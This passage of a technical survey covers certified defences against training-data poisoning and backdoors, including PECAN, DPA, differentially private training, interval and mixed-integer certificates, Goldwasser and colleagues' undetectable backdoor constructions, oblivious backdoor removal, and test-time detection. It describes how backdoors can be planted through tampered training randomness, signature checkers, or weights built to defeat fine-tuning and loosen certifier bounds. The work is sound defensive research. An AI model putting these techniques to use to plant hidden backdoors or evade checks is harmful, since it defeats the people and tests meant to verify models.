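On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip, their own earlier method, against attackers who change one pixel per image. PECAN had the higher certified accuracy up to a poison rate of 0.23% with 600 models, 0.39% with 1,200 and 0.63% with 3,000. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, only BagFlip certified anything. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to BagFlip counting a replaced image as one change while PECAN counts it as two. Even a unanimous vote of 3,000 PECAN models covers only 750 replacements, or 1.25% of the training set.

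On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every poison rate tested. BagFlip can flip 20% of the pixels on MNIST, but on these datasets it had to limit flipping to 5% of the features to keep its accuracy. But the poison rates were tiny. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote covers 25 replaced images out of 50,000, and with 400 models on EMBER it covers 100 files out of 600,000. The Narcissus attack alters 25 images, which would reach the limit on CIFAR-10.

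PECAN can also certify against faint patterns. Zhang and colleagues tested l-infinity limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and got certified accuracy similar to that for a one-pixel trigger. The MNIST limit covers a shift of 5/255 on every pixel, but the CIFAR-10 limit is too small for it, and far too small for the 48/255 trigger that Narcissus uses at test time.

The malware attack shows how much PECAN relies on abstaining. These are the results on malware with the trigger:

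| Defence | Called harmless | Called malware | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 33.6% | not applicable |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| DPA | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

For the three certified methods, the first two columns count only certified answers. The best of five defences without proofs classified 36.3% of the malware as harmless. When Zhang and colleagues used PECAN's vote without the certificates, it classified 25.5% as harmless and identified the other 74.5% correctly, so most of the drop from 36.3% to 1.2% comes from withholding uncertified answers. PECAN also failed to certify an answer for 41.0% of ordinary harmless programs, so a virus scanner built on it would need another way to handle those files.

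Feature Partition Aggregation splits the features, rather than the examples, among the models. It identified more malware than PECAN when the attacker used a single fixed trigger (34.3% against 21.4%), but less when the attacker used three different triggers (13.1% against 27.0%). It also can't cover attacks that change labels or add or delete examples.

Training 3,000 models on MNIST took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, and computing the vote formula afterwards takes almost no time. BagFlip needed eight hours to prepare its lookup table. For the one-pixel tests, PECAN used small networks with four fully connected layers, because CROWN-IBP abstains more often on deeper and more complex networks. A more precise method took 42 minutes to certify a single input from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for 100 larger networks.

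### Why private training resists poison

Differential privacy was first a way to publish results from personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was in it. A randomized algorithm $M$ has this property, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $S$ and all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. (These symbols have nothing to do with the size or pattern of a trigger.) Small values mean that the outcome reveals little about any single example.

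The same inequality limits what a poisoner can do, because "the trained model gives label 4 to this input" is one such set of outcomes. Suppose training is random, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, and 90% of the models trained on clean data give the right label. The other 10% give a wrong label, and adding one poisoned example can raise this share to at most $0.1\,e^{0.5}\approx 16.5\%$. Three poisoned examples can raise it to at most $0.1\,e^{1.5}\approx 44.8\%$, so most models still give the right label. With four, the bound is 73.9%, so a majority for the right label is no longer guaranteed.

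The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the weights that would reduce its error (the gradient), and moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD makes three changes at each step:

1. Draw the batch at random, including each example independently with a small probability $\gamma$.
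2. Shorten any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed length $C$, so that no example can pull harder than that.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the sum of the gradients.

A poisoned example can move the weights by at most $C$ in any one step, whatever its image or label. RAB's guarantee shrinks as the trigger grows because its noise has to mask the trigger in the image, whereas the noise in DP-SGD only has to mask a gradient of limited length.

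### The privacy-profile certificate

DP-SGD protects only the training data, so a backdoor certificate also needs protection for the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise on the test input. The joint guarantee is hard to work out because a training run has thousands of random steps and the test-time noise is a different kind of step.

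A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is too crude for this, so Saxena and colleagues use the privacy profile, a function $\delta(\varepsilon)$ that gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. They describe each random step by a pair of simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs before and after an attack. The logarithms of the probability ratios between the two distributions add across steps, so a program can compute the distribution of their sum and convert it into a profile for the whole procedure.

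If the leading label has a vote share of at least $p_1$ and every other label has at most $p_2$, the label cannot change when

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)>1 .$$

The first term is a lower bound on the leader's share after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the share that does not go to a given rival. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the leader must still be ahead of that rival.

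In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Saxena and colleagues used $\sigma=3$, $C=1$ and batches of about 128 images out of 50,000, so $\gamma=0.00256$. They observe that with such settings a training step behaves much like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$, here about 1,172. If $r$ poisoned examples all act in the same direction, they shift each step by at most $r$. Over $T$ steps, the total shift is roughly $r\sqrt T/1172$ standard deviations of the accumulated noise, or about $0.048\,r$ for the 3,125 steps in eight passes through the data.

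The test-time noise adds another shift, equal to the size of the trigger divided by the noise level. The two combine like perpendicular distances. With vote shares of 99% and 1%, the total has to stay below 2.33, as in the formula for smoothing a single input:

| l2 norm of the trigger | Added or deleted examples covered, roughly |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 48 |
| Equal to the noise level | 44 |
| Twice the noise level | 24 |

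Longer training weakens the guarantee, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. With 15 passes instead of eight, the number of examples it covers falls from 48 to about 35. The defender has to train many models privately to establish a vote share of 99%, so the method still has the main drawback of randomized smoothing.

### A mistake in an earlier certificate

Liu, Cullen and colleagues had already used DP-SGD to certify models against poisoning in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023). They described the noise with Rényi differential privacy, another measure of how far two distributions differ. When $r$ poisoned examples are all in the batch and pull in the same direction, they can shift the summed gradient by up to $r$ times as much as one example can. According to Saxena and colleagues, the 2023 paper's theorem on several poisoned examples assumes that any number of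 them can shift it by no more than one can.

The corrected theorem replaces the noise level $\sigma$ with $\sigma/r$. For $r=10$ poisoned examples and $\sigma=3$, the effective noise is 0.3, so the original theorem could overstate the guarantee considerably.

The correction is sound but pessimistic because it treats every batch with at least one of the ten poisoned examples as if it contained all ten. With $\gamma=0.00256$, about 2.5% of batches contain at least one, but almost none contain all ten. The privacy-profile method accounts for the number of poisoned examples in each batch, so it gives a stronger certificate.

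### Noise on top of a split dataset

DPA also has a privacy profile, if a random choice of one part replaces the vote of all $N$ models. Each label's probability is then its share of the votes. Suppose the attacker's $R$ changes affect at most $R$ parts. If the test-time noise has the profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, the combined profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

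With probability $R/N$, the chosen part is altered, and the formula counts those votes as lost. The remaining models are trained on clean data, so the attack can affect them only through the trigger, which the test-time noise partly hides. Setting $R=0$ gives the ordinary certificate against evasion, and removing the trigger recovers DPA's count.

This table shows the share of a two-way vote that the leader needs with 100 parts and Gaussian noise at test time:

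| Altered parts | No trigger | Trigger half the noise level | Trigger equal to the noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 76.5% | 88.6% |
| 25 | 75% | 86.8% | 94.3% |

The theorem counts a substituted example as one change, which is correct only if the new example goes into the same part as the old one. If a hash of the content assigns examples to parts, the two may go into different parts, so the substitution should count as two changes, as it does in PECAN.

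Unlike PECAN, this method doesn't need a proof for every network, so it can use larger ones. Saxena and colleagues used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. As with RAB, the guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST produced joint certificates, with certified accuracy plotted against the number of added or deleted examples for several sizes of test-time change. They compared DPA with 100 parts to ten passes of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and DPA with 100 and 130 parts to eight passes on MNIST. The results show that the calculation works for a network of practical size, but the attacks covered are still limited. DPA with 100 parts can never certify more than 50 added or deleted examples, which is 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

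In another MNIST experiment, the attacker could slightly change a limited number of training images and change the test image by at most 0.2 in l2 norm. The 0.2 limit excludes the one-pixel BadNets trigger and a shift of 5/255 on every pixel.

For this attack, the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and the theorem multiplies the profile of DP-SGD by the chance that this noise fails to hide the change. That chance is 0.383 for one image altered by the noise level. The theorem uses the same factor for $K$ altered images, which is right if the limit applies to their combined change. If each image may change by that much, the combined change can be $\sqrt K$ times as large, and the factor should be closer to 1.

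### Bounds on every weight update

Voting and private training both change how the defender trains. A defender can instead take an ordinary training run and work out how far an attacker could have moved its result. FullCert (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) both do this.

In the simplest version, every weight has an interval instead of a single value. At the start the intervals have no width, because the initial weights are known. At each step the program computes bounds on the gradients that hold for every permitted change to the batch and every set of weights inside the current intervals, then uses these bounds to compute the new intervals. The final intervals contain the weights of every network that the attacker could have produced. If all of those networks give an input the same label, the label is certified against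 the poisoning.

Sosnin and colleagues consider attackers who alter up to $n$ training examples within set limits, attackers who remove up to $n$, and attackers who replace up to $n$ with anything. They describe FullCert as narrower, because it assumes small changes to all the training examples and doesn't cover an attacker who completely replaces a few. Their own method assumes that the initial weights, the settings and the order of the examples are fixed, so each certificate applies to one particular training run.

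The intervals tend to grow with every step. Each update subtracts one interval from another, and in interval arithmetic the width of the result is the sum of the two widths. The calculation treats the weight and its gradient as independent, although the gradient depends on the weight and usually pushes it back down when it is too high.

For example, take a model with a single weight $w$ that outputs $w$ for every input, and let the attacker move a label of 1 anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and squared error, each update is $w\leftarrow w-0.1(w-y)$. The true range of $w$ levels off at a width of 0.2, but the interval width grows by more than 10% at every step:

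| Training steps | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2,756 |

The interval bound is sound at every step but becomes useless long before step 100. Growth rates differ in real networks, but their bounds have the same weakness. Sosnin and colleagues describe tighter alternatives. Polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, can record that two weights move together, but they require solving several optimization problems at each step. Mixed-integer constraints are even more precise but much slower.

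### Exact certificates for tiny models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing error by writing the whole training run as one mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 if not. Equations describe every prediction, gradient and weight update, and the final model's answers on the test set. The solver searches for the poison that does the most damage.

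During the search, the solver keeps the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage that any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the bound, the attack is the worst possible and the bound is an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose.

The method is sound and complete, but the experiments were very small. All of them used a model with a single linear layer:

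| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 4 |
| Halfmoons (artificial points) | 100 | 9 |
| Diabetes (patient records) | 320 | 10 |

On Iris, the solver handled an attacker who could replace eight examples, but training lasted only 16 weight updates (four passes in batches of 20). On Halfmoons, it could prove within an hour that an attack was the worst possible only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and nearly 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Each extra training step also makes the problem harder to solve, because it adds equations for every example in the batch, and these multiply weights by other unknowns.

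Interval methods such as Abstract Gradient Training run much faster, but they certified 0% of the test examples on these datasets. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being small, which makes sense because eight poisoned examples can fill 40% of a batch of 20. In a large dataset, they would usually be spread over many batches.

Limits on the training data alone do not cover a trigger, for the same reason as in DPA. For a joint certificate, the final calculation must let the test input vary along with the weights. FullCert carries its bounds through both training and inference. Abstract Gradient Training can in principle do the same, since its theorem applies to any property of the final weights, including whether every input in a given ball gets the same label. In the exact method, the defender would add the trigger as another set of variables. Sosnin and colleagues suggest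 this extension, but their experiments cover only attacks on the training data.

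## Why is certification harder when the training data and algorithm are unknown?

Certificates based on noise, resampling, split data or private training all require the defender to run the training, but the customer in the BadNets scenario has only the finished network. In their 2023 paper on universal perturbations, Zeng and colleagues called it an open question whether a defender could certify such a network in a way that is "agnostic to the underlying training algorithm and data".

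### What the defender loses

Training-stability and joint certificates both compare the suspect model with one trained on different data. A defender who has neither the training data nor the algorithm cannot work out what that other model would have predicted, and so can use only the finished-model certificate.

A poisoning budget doesn't help either, because the attacker may not have touched the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who runs exactly the algorithm the client asked for on the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. The network has a backdoor even though none of the training examples are poisoned. In another of the paper's attacks, the attacker adds a backdoor to a network someone else has already trained, without seeing any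 training data. The defender therefore has to allow for any possible weights.

The defender also can't build stability into the training, as RAB, bagging and DP-SGD do. With only one finished model, the defender has no votes from several models to count and no training noise of a known size. The defender can still add noise to the test input, but can't train the network to cope with it.

Training the suspect network a little further might seem a way to disrupt a backdoor, but the attacker can prevent this. Goldwasser and colleagues put three copies of a network side by side and add a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same. Every gradient is then zero, and gradient descent leaves the network exactly as it was. (A defender who reads the weights would notice the three copies and could keep just one.)

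Recovering the training data wouldn't necessarily reveal whether there was an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose some of the speed-limit signs in a dataset, and no other signs, have a yellow square on them. An attacker may have added the squares, or a road authority may put them on its signs. The files could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on the files alone can tell the cases apart. Someone who knows what the local signs look like could tell them apart, but that knowledge is an assumption about the data.

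### Exact verification and loose bounds

The finished-model certificate is still possible in principle, but computing it exactly is very hard. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-hard even for one input and a small network of ReLUs, which are neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Checking a shared trigger on many images can't be easier in general, because one image is a special case.

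Certification is hard because networks can compute logic. A neuron that adds two binary inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2 computes "and", and similar neurons compute "or" and "not", so an attacker can write any logical formula as a network. Deciding whether some input in the ball makes that network output 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

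NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a network from ordinary training may be much easier to certify. But an attacker who chooses the weights can aim for the worst case.

The attacker can also make the fast bounds that most certifiers use instead too loose to be useful. Take a network in which the right label leads by 1 throughout the ball. The attacker adds two identical ReLU neurons, whose shared input can range from −0.1 to 0.1, then adds 100 times the first output to the lead and subtracts 100 times the second. These two terms always cancel, so the network's answers don't change. But interval arithmetic treats the outputs as independent, each ranging from 0 to 0.1, so the computed change in the lead can be as large as 10 in either direction. The lower bound on the lead drops from 1 to −9. Bounding each ReLU with straight lines is more precise, but still gives a lower bound of −4 at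 best.

Such weights can prevent the defender from getting a certificate, but they can't produce a false one, because the bound is still below the true lead. A customer who accepts only certified networks is therefore safe from this trick, but honest suppliers then have to train networks with tight bounds.

### What a proof about the weights covers

Although it is harder to obtain, a certificate for the finished model holds no matter how the weights were produced, even if the attacker tampered with the random numbers used in training. It also doesn't depend on the defender's estimate of how many examples the attacker poisoned, which could be too low.

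The proof also avoids the problem Khaddaj and colleagues raised. If no vector in the ball changes many answers, the defender doesn't need to know whether a feature is natural or planted.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The defender still has to find the proof, and results from cryptography suggest that this could be infeasible for some models. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models with the backdoor from models that the ordinary training algorithm produces. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, a number that sets how hard the underlying cryptography is to break. A test fails to distinguish the two kinds of model if its probability of flagging a model differs between them by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter.

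The definition has a weaker version for black-box tests, which use only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, and a stronger version for white-box tests, which can also use every weight.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that the holder of a secret key attaches to messages. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the key can produce one. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network returns the answer the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise it returns its ordinary answer.

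With a signature of $n$ bits, the attacker changes at most $n+1$ input values. Each input needs its own signature, so the backdoor has no fixed trigger pattern and is not a universal perturbation. A sample-wise certificate could cover it, but one for perturbations shared across inputs would not. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones, but someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature checker.

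The white-box constructions do use one fixed vector. The main one concerns networks with a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying the matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$ and adding the results. An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution, draws the $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and trains only the $w_i$. The attacker first picks a secret vector $v$. They then draw each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes $\langle g_i,v\rangle$ almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to the input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

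$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+v\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that no ordinary input lies too close to the boundary between the two labels. Since $v$ is the same for every input, it is a universal perturbation with a known norm. Anyone who sees one image before and after the change can subtract to get $v$ and use it on other images.

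The other white-box construction uses a network that averages the outputs of a hidden layer of ReLUs and returns the positive label if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker gives the hidden weights extra variance along one secret direction, so adding a vector in that direction to an input raises the average. This can change a label only from negative to positive, as in a backdoor with one target class.

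All three results depend on unproven assumptions, although cryptographers and complexity theorists widely accept assumptions of this kind:

| Backdoor | What the test may use | Change to the input | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Answers to queries | Different for each input | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Cosine network | All weights and the training data | One fixed vector | At least one of two standard problems about lattices is hard even for quantum computers |
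| ReLU network | All weights and the training data | One fixed vector | The planted clique problem, about finding a hidden group of linked points in a random network, is hard |

### Why a hidden backdoor could block certification

Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. Their argument has these premises:

1. Some training method produces models that are robust at radius $\epsilon$.
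2. An attacker can produce models in which every input has another input within $\epsilon$ that gets a different answer.
3. No efficient test can tell the honest models from the attacker's.
4. The certifier is sound, so it never certifies one of the attacker's models as robust at $\epsilon$.
5. The certifier runs efficiently and uses only the kind of access that the test in premise 3 may use.

Suppose the certifier certified 60% of the honest models. It would certify none of the attacker's, so running it would efficiently tell the two apart, which contradicts premise 3. The certifier must therefore fail to certify almost all the honest models, even though they are robust. If it has a 0.1% chance of error, it can certify at most about 0.1% of honest models.

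The argument applies to sample-wise certificates, and also to certificates for shared vectors if the hidden change is one fixed vector. It doesn't apply to a certifier that may run for exponential time, such as a complete method on a large network. It concerns how running times grow, so it can't show that any particular network is impossible to certify.

An attacker can add a signature backdoor to the output of any training method, so no efficient black-box certifier, which only queries a model, can certify that model. This rules out little, because the usual bound methods read the weights, where a signature checker may be visible.

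For certifiers that read the weights, the argument requires a white-box backdoor in a training method whose honest models are robust. The two existing constructions don't appear to provide one. In the honest cosine network, the correlation between a hidden value at $x$ and at a point a distance $r$ away is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. At a distance of 0.5 this is only 0.007, so the network's answers at the two points are almost unrelated. The planted vector has a length of at least 2, and a certifier could not validly certify the honest network at that radius even if the attack did not exist.

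The honest ReLU network has a similar weakness. Every input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.4, so a useful threshold has to be close to 0.4. Making an input slightly longer is then enough to raise its average above the threshold.

Goldwasser and colleagues state their conclusion for an idealized training algorithm that returns perfectly robust models, so these weaknesses don't make it wrong. But they mean that nobody has yet used these constructions to show that an attacker can block certification of a real robust network. The constructions are better evidence against detecting backdoors by inspecting weights than against certification.

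The planted vector is also large. In the cosine construction, a vector that changes $k$ values has an l2 norm of $2\sqrt k$, so a typical changed value moves by about 2. An attacker couldn't make changes that large to an image whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the method would need inputs with a wider range.

A client could avoid the problem by asking the supplier for a cryptographic proof that the training ran correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the client must supply them, because tampering with those numbers is enough to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only when the client knows which algorithm to ask for and is buying only computing power.

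### Averaging the answers around an input

A defender who can't certify the suspect model $h$ can certify a different model made from it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider models that output a number between −1 and 1, and replace each answer with the average over noisy copies of the input:

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb E\left[h(x+z)\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They prove that, for any two inputs,

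$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

This holds for any $h$, including one designed by an attacker, and the defender needs only a fixed number of queries to estimate $\tilde h(x)$ to a given precision. The result is consistent with the argument about certifiers because $h$ itself remains uncertified.

If the average at $x$ is 0.8, the bound shows that the average stays positive for any change with an l2 norm below about $0.21\sigma$. The bound is quite loose. For a model that always outputs −1 or 1, an average of 0.8 means that the model outputs 1 for 90% of the noisy copies, and the formula by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$.

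Averaging can make $\tilde h$ less accurate than the original model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the mean error on inputs with $d$ values, provided that the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region. This guarantee is weak for images with brightness between 0 and 1. Two such images are never more than $\sqrt d$ apart, so if any two have correct answers of −1 and 1, $L$ must be at least $2/\sqrt d$, and the permitted extra error is at least $4\sigma$. Always answering 0 gives an error of at most 1, so the guarantee is of little use once $\sigma$ reaches 0.25. The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller, and the defender can measure it on clean labeled data.

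The defender also has to choose $\sigma$ without knowing the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can use error-correcting codes to make the signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the change the backdoor uses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection to averaging. An attacker who wants a wrong answer at one chosen input can corrupt the model's answers in the whole region around it, so the noisy copies mostly get the wrong answer too. The region is so small a share of all inputs that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. The finished-model certificate is then valid, but it protects a wrong label.

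The remedy is to query the model far from the suspicious input. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user picks a random number $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses $P$ again to add the two results. All three results are correct together at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer almost always gives $x+y$, even though the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

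For a model, the method has to rely on some structure in the correct answers. The simplest case is a quantity that depends almost linearly on the inputs:

1. Take the input $x^*$ and draw two other points on a line with it, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
2. Ask the suspect model for its predictions at those two points.
3. Draw a straight line through the two predictions and read off the value at $x^*$.
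4. Repeat and take the median.

The attacker may have chosen $x^*$ but not the two random points. If the model is accurate on most inputs, it is probably accurate at both. The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input values. By contrast, learning the linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of input values.

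The method greatly magnifies small errors, because in high dimensions the two points usually lie far from $x^*$. With $n$ input values, the suspect model has to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs for the corrected prediction to be within $\delta$. An MNIST image has 784 values, so the model has to be 15,680 times more accurate than the corrected prediction. A refined version reduces the growth in error if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree $d$, the error grows by a factor of the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is nearly ten million for degree 2 and 784 inputs.

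Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method that produces a whole clean model. It works when a limited number of simple patterns in the inputs, each with a substantial weight, nearly determine the correct labels, as in shallow decision trees. An algorithm finds these patterns by querying the suspect model, and the defender then estimates their weights from clean labeled examples. The attacker can't influence which patterns the algorithm finds without making the model noticeably inaccurate. For some labeling functions of this kind, the method is more efficient than learning a model from the examples alone.

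This work guarantees that the output is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of random labeled examples, so they only have to trust an assumption about the correct labels. Such an assumption is unavoidable because, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, secure removal can't work for every distribution of data. They call their results preliminary. The methods don't yet apply to image classifiers because nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels. A clean model may also be vulnerable to universal perturbations, which removing a backdoor would leave in place.

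### Learnability and detection at test time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise an input that activates a backdoor. They define the problem as a game over a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to some size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
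2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The defender can win this game because $x^*$ is chosen at random in step 2. If the attacker could choose $x^*$ too, they could make the two cases look the same by swapping the roles of $f$ and $f^*$. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input and nature pick the distribution.

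With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension of the class times $\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of one half. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of 0.1%.

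To do this, the defender labels a small random set of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer at the input in question. The set has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so the chance that it contains an input where the attacker changed the answer is at most about one in five. The defender repeats this many times with new sets and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

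This also shows that if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can protect it. Without such an algorithm, the defender may have no efficient strategy. Christiano and colleagues prove that there is none for the class of polynomial-size logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike. The attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, changes its answer at $x^*$ alone, and obfuscates the result, so that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

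Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so an efficient defence for arbitrary weights is impossible in this game under the same assumptions. One may still be possible for networks that resemble ordinarily trained ones, but a defender who knows nothing about the training can't assume the network is one of them.

Restricting the class of models can make the defender's task much easier. For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf far from the root, and ordinary inputs rarely reach such a leaf. The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no training data.

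## How can a finished model be certified against every small shared trigger?

Despite these hardness results, Zeng and colleagues' 2023 paper on universal perturbations presented what they call the first method for certifying a finished network against shared triggers. The defender supplies the network, a batch of labeled images and a radius $\epsilon$. The method returns a lower bound on $W(\epsilon)$, the network's accuracy on those images when the most damaging vector in an l-infinity ball of that radius is added to every image.

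For every image, a program first computes a simple lower bound on the right label's lead over each wrong label. A solver then searches for the single vector that lowers these bounds the most across the whole batch.

### Linear bounds on the lead

The lead depends on the trigger in a complicated way because every ReLU bends at zero. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the input $z$ of a ReLU can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

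$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is already straight there and needs no approximation.

The program starts with the formula for the lead and works back through the network layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU's output with the lower line if that output raises the lead, and with the upper line if it reduces the lead. The steps between the ReLUs are already linear, so the formula stays linear back to the input.

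Zeng and colleagues used an existing program for this, auto_LiRPA, but treated the image as fixed and the trigger $\delta$ as the only unknown. For image $x_i$ with true label $y_i$, and for each wrong label $j$, the result is

$$f(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}-f(x_i+\delta)_j\;\ge\;a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\qquad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ has one coefficient for each value in the image, and $b_{ij}$ is a number. The bounds for different images can be combined because they all use the same unknown $\delta$.

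For example, suppose the trigger is a single number $d$ between −1 and 1, and the lead is $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(1+2d)$. The ReLU's input $z$ ranges from −1 to 3, so its upper line is $0.75(z+1)$. This gives a lower bound on the lead of $0.5-1.5d$, which is positive for $d$ below 1/3. The true lead is positive for $d$ below 1/2, so between 1/3 and 1/2 the network is right, but we can't prove it from the bound. Errors like this build up over the layers, so bounds for deep networks are usually looser.

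(Clipping fits into this scheme too. Limiting a value $z$ to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, so the defender can add it as an extra layer.)

### Why sharing the trigger helps

A sample-wise method finds the worst trigger for each bound separately. That trigger moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the bound, so the bound's minimum is $b_{ij}-\epsilon\|a_{ij}\|_1$. If this minimum is positive for every wrong label, the image is certified individually. But the worst trigger for one image may be harmless to another.

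Suppose the trigger is again one number $d$ between −1 and 1, and the lead is at least $0.5+d$ for image A and at least $0.5-d$ for image B. The worst-case bound is −0.5 for both images, at $d=-1$ for A and $d=1$ for B. A sample-wise method therefore certifies neither image, and the certified accuracy is 0%.

A shared trigger uses the same $d$ for both images. The bound for A fails only if $d$ is −0.5 or lower, and the bound for B fails only if $d$ is 0.5 or higher. No value of $d$ meets both conditions, so the bound always holds for at least one image, and the certified accuracy is 50%. The proof doesn't identify which image, because that depends on the trigger.

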